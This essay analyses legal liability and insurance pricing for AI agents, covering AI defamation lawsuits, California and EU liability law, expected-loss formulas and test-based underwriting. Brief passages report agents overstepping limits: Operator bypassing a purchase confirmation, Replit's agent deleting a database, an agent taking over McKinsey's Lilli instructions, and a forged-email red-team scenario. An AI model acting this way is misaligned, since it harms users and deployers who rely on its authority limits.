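Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has unusually good evidence that false AI-generated text drove customers away. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company. There had never been such a lawsuit. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), included a saved copy of the AI text, showing its web address and the sources it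 cited. The company also identified a customer who ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 and blamed the search results.

*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company has tangible losses and is apparently not a public figure. A rival installer whose customers had quietly gone elsewhere would have suffered the same harm but had almost no evidence to show a court.

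In the latest reported ruling, on 9 January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. Whether Google is liable, and for how much, remains undecided. Wolf River put the amount at $24.7 million for 2024 alone and later at $110 million to $210 million overall. An insurer setting money aside for such a claim would have little basis for narrowing that range.

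Robby Starbuck, an activist, has weaker evidence of who read the false statements about him. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google objected that he had not said who received them. Starbuck replied that two people had approached him about them, and that Google's AI had generated a response saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that he could not rely on the output of a system he accused of making things up. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, under a standard that requires only that the claim could possibly succeed.

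Starbuck also relies on the AI's statements to show that Google acted with the knowledge or recklessness that a public figure must prove. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational". An AI system's account of its own behaviour may be as unreliable as the statement in dispute, so Google's server records would be much better evidence of who saw what. A refund agent's apology to a customer may likewise be unreliable evidence that the agent made an error.

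A warning from the victim can make fault easier to prove. James Keene alleges that Google kept publishing false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he had reported them. A federal judge let part of his case proceed that month, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). If the retailer ignored a complaint about double charges, an excusable error could become negligence.

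A German court went further and ruled against Google over its AI-generated search summaries. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google argued users know better than to trust AI blindly and can check its answers. The Munich court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because the sources they cited did not support them. It ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to $285,000 for a violation. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reports that Google will appeal. If the reasoning survives the appeal and other courts adopt it, a notice telling customers to check the agent's work will do little to protect a deployer from liability.

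### US state law on the claim that the AI acted alone

California has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. Since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the deployer, the developer and the model supplier.

The statute bars defendants from pleading that an AI agent acted alone, but it leaves them other defences. Suppose a retailer's agent pays a fraudster who has broken into a supplier's email account and sent new bank details. The retailer can still argue that the fraud was unforeseeable, or that the supplier shares the blame for using a weak password. The supplier must still prove its case, and the statute gives it no new right to see the agent's records.

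*AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, notes that Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so the rule against blaming the agent may change few results. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill. The rule may also make a business's own records more valuable, because its best remaining answer to a negligence claim is evidence that it tested the agent, limited its authority and watched what it did.

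Other states have considered broader changes. MultiState describes bills that would make businesses pay for financial losses caused by misleading customer-service bots, and bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI systems. Some proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect firms that follow recognised risk-management practices. An insurer covering the retailer in several states might find that liability is easier to prove in some than in others.

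### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability law adopted in 1985 for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old law, so insurers will have claims under both laws for years. Some summaries, such as Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, give the cut-off as 9 December. That date left products first sold on that day under neither law, until a correction published in May 2026 closed the gap.

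Article 4 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the maker of any defective component that caused the defect. Components include online services that the product needs to work, so a company that hosts the underlying model may be liable alongside the agent's developer. The hosting company can avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that the defect came from the design of the product built around its model. A business that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer.

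The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 entitles her to relevant evidence that the defendant holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court can require the defendant to present it in an understandable form, which matters when an agent's log runs to thousands of lines. Under Article 10(2), the court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

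- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Under Article 10(3), the court also presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. In technically complex cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both under Article 10(4) if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them despite disclosure and shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

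Suppose a household AI agent deletes a family's photographs. The family can show that the files disappeared while the agent was tidying them, but not why. If the developer has a log and withholds it, the court presumes a defect. The outcome is less clear if the developer never kept a log, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The family could then rely on Article 10(4), but would have to persuade the court that a defect was likely. This may give developers some reason to keep fewer records, though a developer without a log would also struggle to rebut a presumption of defect.

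These rules would do little for the retailer's customers and suppliers. Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 covers only death, injury, damage to property that is not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. Neither a double charge nor a deleted business database like the one in the Replit case is covered. The directive matters much more to an insurer covering the developer of an agent that runs home appliances or stores private files. That developer cannot limit its liability to victims by contract, and an insurer that has compensated a victim and taken over her rights may claim in her place.

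A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people with financial losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to a 2024 draft from the Council of the European Union, the proposal contained common rules on the disclosure of information and the burden of proof. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it has since done so. National law therefore still determines what a customer must prove when she accuses an EU retailer of supervising its AI agent carelessly.

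### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Even a claimant who can prove everything may go unpaid. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm has too little reason to prevent harm greater than its assets, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose:

firm's expected liability = chance of harm × harm or assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a software firm has $1 million in assets and an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. A safeguard costing $15,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $50,000 of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But if the firm is strictly liable, it can pay no more than its assets, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments only from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. The firm therefore saves money by not buying it.

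Negligence gives this firm a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard than strict liability does. If a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it frees the firm from liability and saves $20,000, more than it costs. But that saving depends on victims being able to show that the safeguard was missing. If they could do so only half the time, the saving would fall to $10,000 and the firm would again not buy it. Poor records can therefore remove this advantage over strict liability.

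An insurer that covers the full $5 million could correct the problem, because it has a reason to care about the whole loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists inability to pay as one of several distortions that insurers might offset by charging for risk or requiring precautions. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.

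But the firm in the example has little reason to buy such a policy. Full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year in expected claims, while the firm stands to lose only $20,000 on average. Weil and colleagues propose making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI. Shavell's later work found that compulsory cover can make matters worse if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, because the firm then no longer has to worry about losing even its own assets.

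One objection to the theory is that companies have other reasons to be careful. Trout accepts that market forces supplement liability for product accidents and small risks, where customers can take their business elsewhere. Managers may also be more careful than the theory predicts because they fear losing their jobs in a bankruptcy. These pressures are weaker when customers never learn that an agent caused the harm, or when the victims are not customers. The biggest developers can pay for most ordinary errors, so the problem applies mainly to small developers and deployers, except in catastrophes where the damages would exceed any company's assets.

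### Raising damages when victims often cannot prove their case

A rich company can also have too little reason to prevent harm. If only half of its victims can prove their claims, it pays for half the harm it does. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages* (1998), argued that courts should raise damages to make up for the cases in which the wrongdoer escapes:

damages per proven case = harm ÷ provability

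Suppose an agent overcharges 100 people by $90 each and only 50 can prove it. The harm is $9,000, but ordinary damages come to $4,500. Double damages would make the company pay $9,000, so preventing a dollar of harm would save it a dollar.

Courts would struggle to apply the formula because they see only the proven cases and have to guess how many others there were. If they doubled damages when 80% of victims could prove their case, the company would pay 1.6 times the harm. It might then give up a useful agent or spend too much on checks. Higher awards would also attract more claims, including weak ones, and so change the share used in the calculation. The awards could also be unconstitutional when very few victims can prove their case. If only 5% can, the formula sets damages at twenty times the harm, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards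 above a single-digit ratio to ordinary damages would be lawful.

Doubling damages also makes it more profitable to hide evidence. A business that stops one victim from proving a $90 overcharge saves $90 under ordinary damages and $180 under double damages. Article 10 instead discourages concealment by presuming a defect when a defendant withholds evidence. Higher damages would also not influence the software firm with $1 million in assets, since it could not pay the original $5 million.

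A further objection is that people who can prove their case would receive more than they lost, while the others would still receive nothing. A state can prevent the overpayment by keeping the extra money. Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* describes a New York law on AI companions that fines violators up to $15,000 a day and directs the money to the state's suicide prevention fund. This gives companies more reason to take care, but it doesn't compensate victims who lack proof.

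The effect of punitive damages also depends on whether a business can insure against them. California does not allow this, but some other states do. Where insurers can cover punitive damages, the premium has to rise with the multiplier, and a business has an incentive to be careful only if its premium reflects its own precautions. Where they cannot, the business pays the extra damages itself, and its premium may not change.

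### How the ease of proof changes the premium

For ordinary damages, leaving aside the retention, policy limit and legal costs, the insurer's average payments are:

insurer's expected payments = harm to other people × provability

Another hypothetical agent does $100,000 of harm to other people each year. If victims can prove 40% of it, the insurer pays $40,000 and the victims bear $60,000. If a new disclosure rule then lets them prove 70%, the insurer pays $70,000. The part of the premium that covers these claims must rise by 75%, although the agent is no more dangerous. An insurer that priced the policy from claims made before the rule would charge far too little.

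The business may take more care, since it now bears more of the harm through its premium or retention. The harm would have to fall by 43%, to about $57,000, for the insurer's payments to return to $40,000. Legal costs could rise or fall. More people will claim, but clear logs can help the insurer settle disputes quickly and reject false claims.

If the business instead stopped saving the agent's conversations and provability fell from 40% to 20%, the insurer's payments would halve to $20,000 and the victims' share would rise to $80,000. The claims record would look as if the business had made its agent twice as safe, and an insurer that gave it a discount on that basis would be rewarding it for keeping worse records.

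## Estimating losses as the system becomes more capable

When the claims record is a poor guide, an insurer can estimate an agent's losses from the way the business uses it:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × S

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, p is the harmful error rate, c is the catch rate, and S is the average loss from an error that gets through. The result is the harm to other people, before the insurer accounts for the retention, the policy limit and victims who cannot prove their claims.

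### The retailer's losses before and after the upgrade

With the weaker model, the retailer's agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year, including messages and look-ups as well as payments. (All the retailer's figures are illustrative.) One action in 20,000 contains a harmful error, or 50 a year. Checks catch 80% of these errors, and the other ten cost an average of $5,000 each, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The average can exceed the $200 refund limit because a clerk may approve a payment to the wrong supplier, and because one fault may affect many customers before anyone notices.

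With the stronger model, the agent takes 3,000,000 actions a year and makes one harmful error per 100,000 actions, or 30 errors a year. That is fewer than before, even though the agent does more work. But checks now catch only 40% of the errors, so 18 go undetected. At $20,000 each, these cost $360,000 a year.

The error rate has fallen fivefold, yet expected loss has risen 7.2 times:

change in expected loss = 3 × 1/5 × 3 × 4 = 7.2

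The agent takes three times as many actions, with a fifth of the error rate, and the average loss has quadrupled. The catch rate has halved from 80% to 40%, so the share of errors getting through has tripled from 20% to 60%. On its own, this drop in the catch rate triples the losses.

Charging by usage would not fully correct the price, because the expected loss per action has risen from 5 cents to 12 cents. An insurer that charged for each of the agent's actions at its old rate would collect $150,000 to cover $360,000 of expected losses.

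### When greater capability lowers the total

The stronger model makes the retailer safer if nothing else changes. Expected loss rises because managers give the agent more work, review it less and raise its limits:

| Arrangement | Harmful errors | Errors that get through | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Stronger model, nothing else changed | 10 | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
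| With three times the work | 30 | 6 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| With lighter review as well | 30 | 18 | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| With higher limits as well | 30 | 18 | $20,000 | $360,000 |

The last step adds the most dollars to the expected loss partly because it multiplies the total from the earlier steps. In any order, the extra work triples the expected loss, the lighter review triples it and the higher limits quadruple it. The better error rate offsets any increase of less than fivefold, so managers could make any one of the three changes and still have a lower expected loss than with the weaker model, but any two would raise it above $50,000.

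The retailer would need an error rate of one in 720,000, or 1/36 of the weaker model's, to make all three changes without raising expected loss. It could instead keep the current error rate and either raise the catch rate to about 92% or limit the average loss to about $2,800. Managers might still accept the extra risk if the agent's work is worth more than the added losses, but the premium has to reflect that risk.

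A more capable model could also raise the catch rate by recognising when it is likely to be wrong and asking for help. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely than older models' did. Recent models were also generally better at reporting lower confidence on tasks they failed than on tasks they completed in the customer-service test, but in open-ended research tasks they had not noticeably improved at this, and some had become worse. If the retailer's agent referred a third of the 18 uncaught errors to a clerk in time, the catch rate would rise to 60% and expected loss would fall to $240,000.

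### Mixing different kinds of work in one average

The formula gives the right total only if S is the average cost of the errors that checks miss. Suppose 20 of the stronger model's 30 errors would cost $2,500 each and the other ten $34,000 each. Checks catch 12 of the $2,500 errors and none of the $34,000 errors. The 18 that remain cost $360,000, an average of $20,000. An insurer that averaged all 30 errors would set S at $13,000 and estimate a total of only $234,000.

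The error rate is also an average, and it can change when the agent's work changes. One error in 100,000 could mean one in 200,000 on routine requests, which make up eight-ninths of the work, and one in 20,000 on complicated disputes, which make up the rest. If disputes grew to two-ninths of the work, the overall error rate would rise by half even with the same model. A business tends to give a more capable agent harder work, so the error rate on last year's tasks may underestimate the rate on this year's. Losses from driverless cars have fallen partly because the cars' job stays much the same as the software improves.

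An insurer can avoid both problems by applying the formula separately to each type of action and adding the results. For the retailer, it would calculate separate figures for small refunds, large refunds, supplier payments and messages.

### Longer tasks and uneven reliability

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by how long a task would take a human expert. The researchers run an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, so it doesn't show how long the agent can safely run alone.

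*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during a one-year insurance policy. A business that upgrades its agent whenever a better model appears could end the year delegating work that nobody considered when the insurer set the price.

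The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

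Time horizons are a rough guide to how much work businesses will delegate, but a poor measure of p. Most task failures harm nobody, because the agent gives up or a person rejects the result. Horizons at 50% or even 80% success are also of little use for estimating rates as low as one harmful error in 100,000 actions. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

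Agents also do worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the tasks that the company's staff give to agents. The agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. An insurer that relied only on the 46% figure would misjudge how often agents succeed at either kind of work.

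*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimated length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success was 33 times the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Part of the gap may come from staff giving agents tasks that no one could complete, an objection Naam considers. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, while ordinary work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

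The gap matters most for actions that are hard to verify. Developers train models for coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI tests produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The update contained few hard-to-verify tasks, so it is weak evidence of how fast models will improve at them. But it gives an insurer a reason not to assume that a fivefold improvement in matching invoices means a similar improvement in judging disputed returns.

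Small changes in wording can also affect reliability. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task in five ways without changing its meaning, and simulated technical faults such as failed connections. Most models performed well despite the faults, but many remained sensitive to the wording. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but not "end my plan". For an insurer, this means errors can cluster, because the same error may affect every customer who uses the second phrase.

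### Incidents and lawsuits as usage grows

Incident data can show whether error rates have fallen enough to offset wider use. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues published an estimate that incidents involving the most advanced AI systems grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. By that estimate, incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years, but the total number of incidents nearly quadrupled.

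In the formula, incidents per use correspond roughly to p × (1 − c), and total incidents to N × p × (1 − c). If the average loss had stayed the same, total losses would also have nearly quadrupled. The average loss would have had to fall by 73% to keep total losses level. The retailer's case is similar. Its uncaught errors fall by 40% per action but rise from ten to 18 a year, an increase of 80%. Because the average loss also grows, the total cost of those errors rises by 620%.

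The incident index is an average of four series:

- reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from the news
- OpenAI's figures on content notices, moderation measures and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative AI in a George Washington University database

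The usage index combines the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer measures. The analysts divided each series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaged the results. They then repeated the calculation with one source left out at a time:

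| | 2025 level (2023 = 1) | Range with one source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents per use | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

Incidents per use also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two sources. The exception counted incidents only from the two companies' disclosures, and incomplete 2023 data distorted its result.

These checks show that no single source produced the decline, but they cannot correct for a bias that the sources share. Businesses have good reason to keep an agent's mistakes quiet, and journalists may lose interest in failures that have become routine. Either would make reported incidents grow more slowly than actual ones. The company figures, by contrast, can rise because a developer looks harder for abuse. They also include harm that the developer prevented, and much of what they count is misconduct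 by users, which has little to do with errors such as a refund agent charging the wrong card.

The only comparison within one company is much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation measures and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while daily ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so the number per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may hide a larger improvement, but one year of data is not enough to tell. The direction of the overall estimate is more credible than its size, and an insurer cannot get a usable error rate for a payments agent from either.

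The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, carried out the analysis. The company certifies AI systems and then adds insurance, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Because it sells both services, a finding that AI is becoming more dependable per use while total incidents rise suits the company. But the report describes its method and weaknesses in detail, including that three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically.

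Lawsuits are closer to what a liability insurer pays for, but the count depends heavily on which suits are included. Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from the year before, which implies about 330 in 2024. For their own index, they found only 173 relevant suits from 2023 to 2025. Some of these were disputes over training data, which a company using a refund agent is unlikely to face. Filings in this set roughly tripled over the period, while business spending on models grew 25-fold.

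A suit also takes time to appear and may fail. Filings can rise because lawyers have found a promising legal theory, even if agents are causing no more harm. An insurer still has to pay to defend those cases, so a rise in weak suits would raise handling costs but leave p unchanged.

### The cost of the worst failures

Incident counts cannot show how S has changed, because a rude message and a ruined business each count as one incident. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing. They contrast Air Canada's small refund dispute with Wolf River's claim for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, and with recent wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions. In another of their cases, an autonomous agent found a flaw in Lilli, an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours the agent could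 read and change the database, including the instructions that govern Lilli's behaviour.

Incidents involving delegated authority are more relevant to the retailer. Besides Replit's deleted database, Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the developer's confirmation step and bought something without the user's confirmation. An insurer that lowers its estimate of S because purchases need approval should therefore find out whether the payment system enforces the approval or the agent is only instructed to ask.

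Greater capability can make losses more severe even when an agent's authority stays the same. A strong agent that misunderstands its task may get past security controls that might have stopped a weaker one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could repair their systems.

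These cases show what can happen, but they are poor evidence that the average loss is rising. Several of the amounts are claims that no court has upheld, and public incident databases rarely record costs. The largest recorded loss also tends to grow as the number of incidents grows. Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs more than $1 million. A sample of 100 incidents has about a 10% chance of including one that large, compared with 63% for a sample of 1,000. The worst loss would probably be larger in the second sample even if agents were no more dangerous.

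For a particular policy, the agent's own limits and access are better evidence of likely losses than what has happened elsewhere. The retailer's higher refund and invoice limits give an insurer good reason to expect larger losses there.

### Tests in place of a claims history

Actuaries normally estimate p and S from past claims. For an agent that may change several times a year, Trout and colleagues propose using tests of the current system. Performance tests put the agent through realistic work and measure how often it fails. In red teaming, specialists deliberately try to make it fail as badly as possible, which gives an idea of severity. The proposed pricing formula is:

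premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the business uses AI. The system factor adjusts for the agent's safeguards, the sector factor for the industry it works in, and the accumulation factor for failures that could hit many customers at once. If all three factors are set to 1 and the profit margin is 10%, the retailer's $360,000 of expected losses would give a premium of $400,000, before legal and administrative costs.

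An insurer has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If the testers ran the agent with its payment filter switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects the filter. A further 25% discount in the system factor for having the filter would make the premium too low.

Measuring a rare error rate directly takes a very large test. If an agent makes no harmful errors in n independent test actions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the retailer's agent makes no more than one harmful error in 100,000 actions would therefore take about 300,000 test actions with no harmful errors. An agent whose true rate was one in 100,000 would pass that test only about one time in 20, so a fair test would have to be even larger.

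A perfect score over a model's 130 attempts in the customer-service test by Rabanser and colleagues would show only that the error rate was below about 2.3%, even if every attempt were an independent action. That would allow up to 69,000 harmful errors in 3,000,000 actions, compared with the 30 in the retailer's example.

Testers can get a much better estimate by concentrating on situations where errors are likely. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a disputed supplier invoice and nearly all the harmful errors occur there. An overall rate of one in 100,000 then means about one error in every 100 such invoices. A test with 1,000 disputed invoices should produce about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, for an expected loss of about $170,000 to $660,000. This approach fails if the testers are wrong about where the errors occur.

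Testers should also run each case several times. If an agent mishandles a case in one attempt out of five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time. Five runs will miss it 33% of the time and ten runs 11%. Testers should check the test's expected answers too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. An insurer relying on the full set would have penalised some agents for correct work.

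Red teaming can show that a loss is possible, but not how large losses could get. Suppose testers send the retailer's agent one forged email about a banking problem, and the agent delays payments to 40 suppliers. If each supplier loses $7,000, the total is $280,000. The $20,000 payment limit doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from payments the agent didn't make. The worst possible loss is therefore at least $280,000, and a more inventive tester might find a larger one. A reliable maximum has to come from controls outside the agent, such as a payment system that alerts a clerk whenever several suppliers go unpaid.

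The forged email would also be a poor guide to how often losses occur. Red-team testers may succeed in half their attempts because they are skilled and persistent, while a real retailer might face such an attacker once in several years. An insurer that used the testers' success rate as p would charge far too much.

Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, doubts that insurers can yet use test results to set prices. In Insurance Thought Leadership, he argues that an insurer needs evidence linking a test score to the frequency of losses, then to their size, and then to results across many policies. He has seen no public demonstration of these links. Scores change with the test, the tester, the model version and the business using it. Some companies that test an agent also insure it. He quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that current methods "were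 not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

This is a serious objection to treating a test score as a claims rate, but an insurer without test results has to rely on worse information. According to Proeve, most of the market prices technology policies on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing how the AI behaves. Those figures would be almost identical for the retailer before and after its upgrade. A test could at least show that the new agent makes fewer errors but can make larger ones.

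Zhu notes that cyber insurers also began with limited claims data and relied on scenarios and assessments of what each business had at stake. He considers developers' safety tests useful evidence of how losses could arise, though he accepts that they are not loss experience. On that view, an insurer should start with a wide range of possible losses, use the tests to rule out the least plausible figures, and narrow the range as claims arrive.

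Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold a product that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The test result triggers payment, so the insurer doesn't have to predict what each error will cost. This suits a business worried about poor performance, but it is less help to a supplier who loses money because an agent that is still meeting its accuracy target makes a single late payment.

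### Losses that come to light after renewal

Claims from the agent's first year should eventually correct a mistaken estimate, but many may arrive too late for the first renewal. Suppose only $180,000 of the retailer's $360,000 in losses has surfaced by then. If the insurer treats that as the total, it will charge half of what it needs to cover the losses.

Actuaries usually correct for this by dividing reported losses by the share that has typically surfaced by that point. Dividing $180,000 by 0.5 gives the correct total of $360,000, but the insurer knows to use 0.5 only if it has watched similar losses develop. Its experience with the weaker model could mislead it, because the lighter review that lets more errors through also makes them slower to surface. If a clerk's evening check had revealed 90% of the weaker model's losses within the year, the insurer might divide by 0.9 and get $200,000,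 which is 44% too low.

The shortfall grows with the agent's workload. If the retailer doubles that workload at renewal and nothing else changes, the expected loss for the coming year is $720,000. A price based on the $180,000 of reported losses would cover a quarter of it. Trout and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that usage jumps when a business moves from a pilot to full operation, so the first year's volume may be an especially poor predictor of the second's.

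A smaller business may also have no claims in its first year by luck. A retailer one-tenth the size, with otherwise identical figures, would average 1.8 uncaught errors a year. If half of them surfaced before renewal, it would have about a 41% chance of having no claims by then.

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, a standard actuarial technique, lets an insurer combine early claims with its original estimate:

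estimated total = reported losses + (original estimate × share not yet reported)

Suppose tests led the insurer to expect $360,000 in losses, with half reported by renewal, but only $90,000 has been reported by then. The method adds the $180,000 expected after renewal to the $90,000 already reported, for an estimate of $270,000. Doubling the reported losses would give $180,000. The early claims lower the original estimate without replacing it, which is sensible when a few late losses could change the total. But the result depends on the share of losses not yet reported. If only a quarter had been reported, the same $90,000 would imply a total of $360,000, and the original price would have been right.

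## Allowing for precautions the insurer cannot see

An insurer pricing a policy for the retailer has to assume what share of the agent's errors the checks will catch. The retailer can change that share the day after it buys the policy. It might give the clerk other work, or expect her to check twice as many payments an hour, and the insurer may never find out.

Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, trace this kind of carelessness to the fact that a policyholder bears the whole cost of a precaution, while the insurer gets part of the benefit. A contract that specified every precaution would solve the problem, but nobody can write one. Car insurers, for example, don't specify how closely a driver must watch the road. An insurer could require the retailer to employ a human reviewer, but could not easily specify how carefully she must read.

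### How much of the loss the retailer must keep

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that extra checks would cost the retailer $100,000 a year and raise the catch rate from 40% to 80%. The number of errors that get through would fall from 18 to six, preventing $240,000 of losses at $20,000 each. An uninsured retailer would buy the checks, because its total cost would fall from $360,000 to $220,000 a year.

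Suppose a policy pays every claim in full and its premium doesn't depend on oversight. The checks still cost the retailer $100,000, but the whole $240,000 saving goes to the insurer, so the retailer doesn't buy them. An insurer that had assumed an 80% catch rate would collect $120,000 for claims and pay out $360,000. Once it found that its assumption was wrong, it would charge $360,000, and the retailer would pay for the extra claims through its premium. The retailer would be $140,000 a year better off if it could convince the insurer that it would keep the checks going.

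A retention restores part of the incentive. If the retailer keeps the same share of every loss, it buys the checks when:

share kept × losses prevented > cost of the checks

The share must therefore exceed $100,000 ÷ $240,000, or about 42%.

| Share of each loss the retailer keeps | Yearly cost without the checks, before premium | Yearly cost with the checks, before premium | Buys the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
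| 100% (uninsured) | $360,000 | $220,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $180,000 | $160,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $108,000 | $136,000 | No |
| 0% (fully insured) | $0 | $100,000 | No |

With a 50% retention, the insurer can expect the retailer to buy the checks, so it needs to charge only $60,000 for its half of the remaining losses. The retailer's total cost is then $220,000. With a 30% retention, the insurer has to charge $252,000, and the retailer's total cost returns to $360,000.

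The 42% has to apply to each loss. A policy might instead make the retailer pay the first $150,000 of losses each year, which is also about 42% of $360,000. But the checks would reduce the year's losses to $120,000, all of which the retailer would pay, so they would save it only $30,000. The annual retention would have to exceed $220,000 for the checks to be worth buying in an average year.

A fixed retention per claim can also fail when errors vary in cost. If every error cost $20,000, a retention of $8,400 per claim would be enough to justify the checks, because preventing 12 claims would save the retailer $100,800. But if 11 of those errors would have cost $2,000 each and the twelfth $218,000, preventing them would save the retailer only $30,400, because it would have paid the full $2,000 for each small error and $8,400 for the large one.

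Even with full liability cover, the retailer still has some reasons to be careful. The clerk who spots a double charge may also spot an overly generous refund, a loss the retailer bears itself. If the checks saved the retailer more than $100,000 a year on such refunds, it would pay for the checks anyway.

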